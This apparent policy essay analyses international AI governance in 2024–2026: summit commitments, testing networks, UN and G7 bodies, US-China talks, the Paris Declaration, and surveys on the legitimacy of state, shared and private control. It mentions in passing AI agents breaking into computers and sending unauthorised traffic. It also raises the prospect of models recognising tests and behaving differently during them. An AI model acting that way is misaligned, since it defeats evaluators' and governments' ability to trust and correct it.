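The companies' role grew at Seoul in May 2024, where 16 of them, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which is why so many frameworks appeared around February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

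The Seoul commitments were stronger on paper than the White House commitments of 2023, and they covered companies from several countries. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the text gave nobody the power to enforce the commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which is hard to reconcile with what it had promised in Seoul.

France widened the agenda in February 2025 and called its meeting the AI Action Summit. More than 60 countries endorsed the final statement, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. Natorski attributes both refusals to the statement's references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The British government said at the time that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and neglected national security. Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that many attendees thought the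 summit was more like a trade show than a forum on managing AI. India's summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, emphasised AI's impact and how countries could share its benefits.

The later summits had good reason to widen their agenda. The UN estimated in 2024 that only the G7 members took part in all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while more than a hundred countries took part in none. A government with no frontier developer may care more about access to models than about restraining the companies that build them. Still, companies made no promise at the later summits as demanding as the one they made in Seoul.

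### A network of testers

The institutes that governments set up after Bletchley formed a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China did not join, but Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) note in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that it has a separate safety network of leading universities and research institutes.

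The members' joint exercises have mainly examined whether testers in different countries can trust one another's results. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers evaluated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could greatly affect the scores. The second used more than 6,000 translated prompts to test two open-weight models in ten languages, including English and Telugu. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and AI-generated ratings of the answers did not always match those of human reviewers. A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, with one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on cyber-attacks. The testers concentrated on how to run such tests, because the methods were too new for the scores to mean much.

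These findings are modest but useful. If a model passes in Singapore and fails in London because the testers set up the same questions differently, neither government can rely on the other's result. Any international body that wanted to restrict models would first have to solve this problem. On Verdier's account, networks of regulators can manage this kind of work.

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The new name describes the joint exercises more accurately but implies a narrower purpose, since members can measure what a model does without taking a view on whether its developer should release it.

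Despite their membership, European governments had no say over the American export controls of June 2026, as Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament.

### The United Nations and the G7

In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that called for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. Kerry and colleagues report that a UN advisory body had proposed a fund, managed by the UN Secretariat, to help poorer countries build their AI capacity, and a new body to coordinate technical standards. Governments accepted neither of these more ambitious ideas. Chesterman, who was the advisory body's principal researcher, writes that there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything on that scale.

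The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel first met in July. Its job is to assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities, and it cannot make rules.

The dialogue's first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to the EU diplomatic service's statement *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (EEAS, 2026), this was the first time all UN members had met specifically to discuss AI governance. Companies and civil society groups also took part, but governments disagree about how much influence such groups should have. In negotiations on the Compact, China and the G77 group of developing countries insisted on a state-led process. An American resolution of 2024 invited companies and other groups to help develop ways of governing AI, whereas a Chinese one mostly asked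 them to support what states were doing.

The G7 is smaller and has usually moved faster. In 2023 its members agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, then designed a way for companies to report how they apply it. Kerry and colleagues call the G7 an incubator, because a few like-minded governments can agree on a text that larger groups later adopt. France hosted the G7 at Évian in June 2026, and a declaration that governments and companies signed in Paris that November lists the G7's AI meeting there among the efforts that prepared the way for it. Being listed is weak evidence that the discussions at Évian changed anything.

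### Two declarations after the summer's incidents

The attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents gave governments a new reason to act. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first version listed leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.

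The statement's signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models crossed certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding and does not define those thresholds.

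The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the statement. Two days before the launch, Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Most of the governments that signed have no leading developer to regulate. Their combined markets are large enough to matter to an American company, but the statement does not threaten to keep untested models out of them.

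On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, where companies can speak but only states can vote. Their companies gained a more formal role on 9 November, when nine governments and nine companies, but no civil society groups, signed the same text in Paris. At earlier summits governments and companies had made separate promises. The governments that signed in Paris included Britain, France and Japan, which had not joined the September statement, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

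The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits developers to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This commitment would cover tests like those that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The signatories also promised to publish test results in a common format in a public repository, unless the results are sensitive. National authorities would set or recognise the safety standards that developers must follow.

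Other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate", which lets them decide when to do so. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incident reports would help. They do not include the two governments with authority over most of the leading developers, or Google, Meta and xAI.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States signed neither declaration but was negotiating with China. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during economic talks on 20 September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Later that week, Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence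 Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Before travelling to China in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government. Washington could use the channel to persuade them that it was an accident, provided they believed the caller. Neither country would have to slow its AI development to set up such a channel.

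Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account was less specific. The state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

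Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In Bessent's version, the new understanding covers more operations, but he did not explain how either country would check that the other was complying. The two countries also continued to compete over technology. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. In early December, it was still unclear whether the alert channel was working.

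In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at leading AI companies, asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). The Shenzhen understanding is probably the closest the United States and China have come to such an agreement. It covers how armies use AI, but not which models companies may build.

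### Who holds the power

Natorski argues that international cooperation on AI develops in the shadow of state hierarchy. Many meetings include companies and civil society groups, but he finds that governments choose the topics, negotiate the final text and decide how to carry it out. For example, experts, companies and campaign groups helped prepare the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The most sensitive talks then took place in private at the request of the United States, which did not want outsiders to learn governments' positions.

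The Paris Declaration, which came after Natorski's study, fits his argument because it puts developers under the oversight of national authorities, even though companies signed it alongside governments. The word "shadow" is a bigger problem for his argument because it implies a credible threat. Norway or Kenya can keep OpenAI out of negotiations, but neither has much to threaten it with if it releases a model they consider dangerous. Natorski shows that states control the diplomacy, but not that most of them control the developers.

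Kerry and colleagues think having many separate institutions is an advantage. They compare the arrangement to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. Bureaucracy or rivalry between great powers could stall a central body, while a loose network of governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers can keep working in smaller groups. The joint tests support this view, as the institutes carried on after the United States and Britain rejected the Paris summit's statement in 2025. Japan, France and Britain could also join a new declaration without waiting for the United States or China.

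The comparison with the internet fails when one country controls something that has no substitute. Foreign users had no other way to access Fable in June, because Anthropic ran it and was subject to American law. Kerry and colleagues recognise a similar limit in military AI, where they say any wider agreement depends on the United States and China agreeing first. A distributed network seems better at producing methods and standards than at protecting its members from a powerful government.

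The legal scholar Matthijs Maas is less committed to a particular design. In *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), he treats the existing bodies as a regime complex, a group of institutions with overlapping responsibilities. Overlap lets governments experiment and learn from one another but makes rules harder to reconcile. Chesterman, reviewing the book, praises this account but says it neglects power. He notes that Maas uses "we" more than 400 times, often when saying what should happen, without explaining why the states and companies able to act would want to.

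Events since have mostly supported Chesterman's argument. The September statement set out what many governments wanted, but they could not make the United States or China accept it. He also stresses the power of companies, which decide what to build and when to release it. The June controls show that the American government can override such decisions. Both the developers and Washington can therefore act without involving the countries that would bear some of the consequences.

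Chesterman also argues that major changes in the global order require a crisis. The world wars, for example, led to the League of Nations and then the UN. The incidents of 2026 led to new declarations and a channel between two rivals, but no new institution. This is consistent with his argument, because he does not claim that every crisis is enough, and a few break-ins by AI agents are far less severe than a world war.

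### Would one central body do better?

Peter Cihon, Maas and Luke Kemp compared a central body with many small ones in *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020). A central body could have more political influence. It would also help poorer countries, whose few diplomats could attend one set of meetings instead of a dozen. And it would leave less room for forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body is most likely to give it the answer it wants.

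But a central body is slow to create and difficult to change, and if a few members or companies capture it, there may be no other body to turn to. It also has to choose between wide membership and strict rules, because rules that nearly every country will accept tend to be weak. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a central body could be better or worse than fragmentation, depending on how well it is designed.

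The record so far fits the conflict between breadth and depth fairly well. More than 60 countries endorsed a general statement in Paris in 2025, while nine governments and nine companies agreed on a more specific one in 2026. But a small group does not guarantee strong rules, and this one did not include the governments that mattered most. The United States has also engaged in forum shopping. It voted against the UN's scientific panel but welcomed direct talks with China, where it could decide what to discuss without satisfying a hundred other governments.

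### Bargaining without an authority

States can agree to strict limits without giving up any power. The United States and China, for example, could sign a treaty banning a certain kind of training and each police their own companies. An international authority would exist only if they let another body make decisions that were binding on them, as euro-area governments did when they gave bank supervision to the European Central Bank.

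The table shows how far the international arrangements extend to the first two of the four powers.

| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | Who tests |
|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | Nobody, though members compare methods | The members together, mostly to improve their methods |
| UN panel and dialogue | Nobody, though the panel can advise and governments can talk | Nobody |
| Paris Declaration | National authorities, with a common framework to follow | Developers and independent evaluators |
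| US-China talks | The two governments, for themselves | Each country, with plans to share methods |
| Institution proposed in September 2026 | The institution could set standards | The institution could enable verification |

None of these bodies, including the proposed institution, would have the power to block a model or hear an appeal. Under the September statement, the institution could convene states after a model crossed a threshold, but the states would have to decide what to do. If the model belonged to an American company and the US government wanted it released, other states could only object or restrict it within their own borders.

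The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot close a reactor, but its inspections make it harder for a government to hide a weapons programme. An AI inspectorate could similarly give states enough confidence in one another to accept limits that none would accept alone. It would need access to AI developers' computers and staff, which only the governments with authority over those developers could guarantee.

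British prime minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies that includes the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could block an agreement. Any agreement would still leave enforcement to national governments unless they chose to delegate it.

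## Who accepts private, shared and state control as legitimate

Legitimacy is the right to decide for others, or people's belief that a body has that right. A government may be able to block an AI model without having the right to decide for everyone who uses it. Surveys can measure belief in a body's legitimacy but not whether that belief is justified. For example, a popular chief executive may have no right to govern anyone, and a fairly run testing institute may be unknown to most of the public.

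### Participation, procedure and results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people taking part in a decision, usually through elections, and output legitimacy comes from solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt, also a political scientist, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether officials follow fair and open procedures, explain themselves and answer for their mistakes.

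Lutnick's letter of June 2026 shows that a decision can have one kind of legitimacy and lack another. It had some input legitimacy, because Americans had elected the president who appointed him. The procedure was poor because he published no evidence and no standard for judging other models. The results are in dispute, because he and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous Fable was. Schmidt argues that good procedure cannot make up for a bad policy, but that biased or corrupt procedure can discredit a government even when voters chose it and its policies work.

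Researchers usually measure only part of legitimacy. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) tested a way of collecting people's values to guide AI models, and participants tended to trust the process. But the researchers did not ask whether they had consulted the right people. They also accept that a full test of output legitimacy would need to measure what the public thinks of the resulting models.

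### The case against each arrangement

UN Today criticised Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public and choose who could use it, on the grounds that nobody elected the people who run AI companies. The objection does not depend on bad behaviour, since Anthropic was being cautious and giving up revenue. Anthropic could reply that any business may choose its customers, which is a good answer for most products but a weaker one when the security of critical infrastructure depends on the choice.

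Shared control makes it harder to say who is responsible. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations give control away one delegation at a time, until nobody is able to refuse. Developers build the models, evaluators can warn developers but not stop them, and governments can regulate only within their borders. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026, but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

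Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish who can stop a model, how long they have had that power, how many decisions changed after a challenge, and whether anyone has used or tested the power. A laboratory could do this without waiting for its rivals. Because naming one person could create a scapegoat, the researchers would judge that person's decision by what they knew at the time. They also concede that a record achieves little if people who ignore warnings face no consequences.

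Networks also favour participants who can afford to attend, as happened in ICANN's meetings and the drafting of the EU's code. Inviting more people does not necessarily help. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, argues that policymakers were not really listening.

Elected governments have the best claim to a mandate, but they can use it arbitrarily, secretly or for partisan ends. The White House kept its testing framework secret. One federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, although an appeals court upheld a related measure.

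Some of these faults are easier to repair than others. A government can publish its criteria and allow appeals, and a network can specify who makes the final decision. But a company cannot gain a public mandate just by behaving well. It would need a law that authorised its role and placed it under outside supervision, like the one Congress passed for the brokers' association.

### Whom Americans trust

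The polling firm YouGov ran the largest survey on this question for Anthropic (2026), an AI company with an interest in the answer. It questioned 51,993 people in the United States in November and December 2025. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The federal government and international bodies each got 20 percent, and independent experts got 43 percent.

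Yet 71 percent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans. People who do not much trust the government can still consistently want it to regulate AI if they trust the companies even less. The word "involved" is also broad enough that someone who only wants the government to fund research could agree.

Experts came first in two other American surveys, but with very different figures. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports the views of 2,036 people surveyed online in early 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Fathom is a non-profit that wants independent experts to have a larger role in overseeing AI. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic. ITIF, the think tank that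 commissioned the survey, published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).

| Survey | Subject of the question | Experts | AI or technology companies | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 43% | 15% | 20% for the federal government |
| Fathom | Trust to ensure that AI has guardrails | 71% | 61% | 51% for federal agencies, 37% for elected officials |
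| ITIF | The most trusted institution on AI decisions | 22% for an independent review board | 14% | 14% for the military |

Trust in companies ranges from 14 to 61 percent across surveys taken only a few months apart, and opinion is unlikely to have changed enough in that time to explain the range. A person may trust Google to put a filter on its chatbot without wanting it to decide how society uses AI. The last survey also reports only each person's first choice, which lowers every figure. The military's 14 percent therefore does not show that trust in it has collapsed since *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which found that 49 percent of Americans trusted it with AI.

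"Independent experts" may be rated well partly because the phrase refers to nobody in particular. Respondents can imagine someone competent and honest, whereas they know who runs the government. An actual panel might be rated lower because it would have members, funders and a record of mistakes.

Trust in the state also depends on who is in office. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reported that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. In the ITIF survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats supported using emergency laws to make AI companies comply. A new president could therefore change how legitimate each party considers state control, even if the institutions stay the same.

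### How the question changes the answer

Support for a principle often falls when the question includes a trade-off. Fathom found that 83 percent of Americans supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most tasks) until the risks are better understood. Asked to choose between international coordination and full American control, they split 49 to 41. Support for holding companies accountable remained high, at 87 percent, even when the question included the companies' legal risks.

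In the ITIF survey, 67 percent said companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government disagrees. Asked to choose, 53 percent would let AI companies restrict uses such as autonomous weapons, while 29 percent would require them to give the military full access. Few respondents named AI companies as the group they trusted most to make decisions about AI. These answers are compatible because a company that refuses to sell something claims much less authority than one that makes rules for everybody. More than half of respondents had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so their views may not have been firm.

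*Lost in Translation* cites a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries. Respondents preferred that the companies developing AI regulate it, but only 21 percent trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. Some may have meant that companies should regulate AI because they understand the models, and others may not have noticed the conflict.

The wording also limits what we can learn from *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a survey of 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. Seventy-eight percent rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Among those who chose another option, more than half picked a partnership, either between countries or between government and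 business.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as no opinion, but it could equally mean distrust of everyone on the list. Operating an AI system is also different from regulating it, so someone might want a partnership to run the most powerful models and a government agency to inspect them.

In their statistical analysis, people's odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23 percent for each extra point of importance they gave to monitoring. Each extra point of concern about Chinese dominance raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14 percent and private firms by about 11 percent. People who fear a rival country therefore seem more likely to favour national control, whether public or private, and people who want oversight seem more likely to favour international control.

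### An experiment in seven countries

Most of these surveys cover only the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied randomly and independently in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This let Lundgren and Tallberg estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

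Safety mattered most to respondents, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. Their preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were each about a quarter as large. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint when people rated them separately, so respondents did not reject rules written by companies.

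| Country | Who should develop the rules | At what level |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Slight preference for firms | International |
| China | Government | National |
| Germany | Government | International |
| India | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | No clear preference | International |
| Britain | Government | International |
| United States | Government | No clear preference |

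People in the two leading AI powers were the least interested in international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade politics, where people's views often reflect their country's competitive position. They suggest that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to private rules because their governments are less equipped to regulate AI.

The preference for government was also unstable. It was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third sets of tasks than in the first, which implies that it was only about 1 point at the start. People may have been forming an opinion as they went along. The experiment offered only governments or firms as options, so it does not show how people would judge rules written jointly by both or by independent experts.

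The published questions in this research rarely separate the four powers, though testing is a partial exception. A Gallup survey from September 2025, which the campaign group Public Citizen cites, found that 72 percent of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI products. We cannot infer from this whether they would let the same experts ban a product.

### Power to stop without a right to rule

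In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Tony Rost, who runs an institute on the governance of superintelligence, rated six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six qualities from political theory. He defined an arrangement as legitimate if it gives public reasons that the people under it could reasonably accept. He also rated corrigibility, meaning whether outsiders have the authority to correct or halt an AI system.

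| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in American courts | Strained | Adequate |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Adequate |
| International nuclear inspections, for comparison | Adequate | Strained |
| British AI Security Institute | Strained | Failing |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Strained |

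Rost concludes that legitimacy is strained more consistently than corrigibility. He argues this is because a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding a model, whereas citizens cannot judge the reasons for a decision they cannot follow. Publishing more information usually helps, but it helps less if a model can recognise a test and behave differently during it, because a good result could then falsely reassure the public.

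The pattern rests on only six cases. Legitimacy is strained or failing in four of them and corrigibility in three. Without the nuclear inspections, the counts are four and two. Rost did all the ratings himself and presents the pattern as a hypothesis. He also warns that the most capable AI has the weakest institutions, so his comparison cannot show which of the two causes the strain. The June export controls, which came after his study, fit his distinction quite well, because Commerce stopped two models without giving reasons the public could assess.

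### Countries and publics without a seat

An American law on frontier AI could have every American voter's support and still lack a mandate from Kenyans who depend on the same models. The usual democratic argument is that people should have some say in decisions that seriously affect them. On that view, the absence of more than a hundred countries from the main AI initiatives is a fault even if the initiatives produce good rules.

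Countries inside the arrangement can answer that those with the developers and the expertise have to act first, and that everyone benefits if they prevent a disaster. This argument bases legitimacy on results, and it is strongest for risks that all countries share. It is weaker for decisions about who gets access to a model or who bears the burden of a delay, where the interests of countries such as the United States and Kenya may conflict.

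Natorski finds that governments in the Global South are increasingly building their own regional frameworks. These frameworks could help the governments agree on common demands, but do not give them power over foreign developers. Giving every government a seat would still leave some people without a voice, since many governments do not answer to voters.

Rost attributes part of the legitimacy of nuclear inspections to a bargain in which countries accept inspection in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Countries without a frontier AI developer might similarly accept common AI rules in exchange for reliable access to models. The nuclear bargain also caused resentment, because five powers kept their weapons while telling others not to acquire them.

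Researchers also know less about public opinion in poorer countries. In Lundgren and Tallberg's sample, 58 percent of Indian respondents were in the highest education group. To correct for this, the survey company counted some less educated respondents as 17 people each. Its online panel could not reach people without internet access.

### Cause or pretext

Distrust of AI companies gives officials an argument for taking control, but it doesn't seem to have driven the main federal interventions of 2026. In February the Pentagon tried to remove limits that more Americans supported than opposed. In June Lutnick cited foreign spies and did not argue that Anthropic lacked a mandate. In August Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 59 percent of Americans wanted strict regulation and that the share who felt angry about AI had risen from 19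 to 30 percent since late 2024, but a month later the White House settled for voluntary promises.

Legislators may respond more to lost trust than officials do. Congress replaced auditors' self-regulation after Enron and WorldCom had discredited it, and many voters in November's midterm elections said AI had influenced their choice. Lost legitimacy can also weaken state control, as when foreign suspicion of American supervision of ICANN helped persuade the United States to give it up.

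Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules which conflict with public preferences will meet more resistance and be harder to sustain. That is plausible, but they measured preferences only once and did not track what happened to any rule. An experiment could test whether telling people about a company's failure makes them more willing to accept state control. It would show whether losing trust makes people want more centralised control, but not whether governments act on that preference.

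Anthropic plans to repeat its survey, which covers every American state, so researchers could check whether the states where trust fell most were the first to pass strict laws. The test would be rough, because the margin of error in the smallest samples is about 9 points. Internal documents would be better evidence if they showed that officials discussed public distrust before deciding to act.

How officials design a new power also gives some indication of their motives. Officials who worry that companies answer to nobody should be willing to publish the reasons for their own decisions and accept appeals. By that test, California's November proposals look much more like an attempt to make control of AI accountable than Lutnick's letter does.
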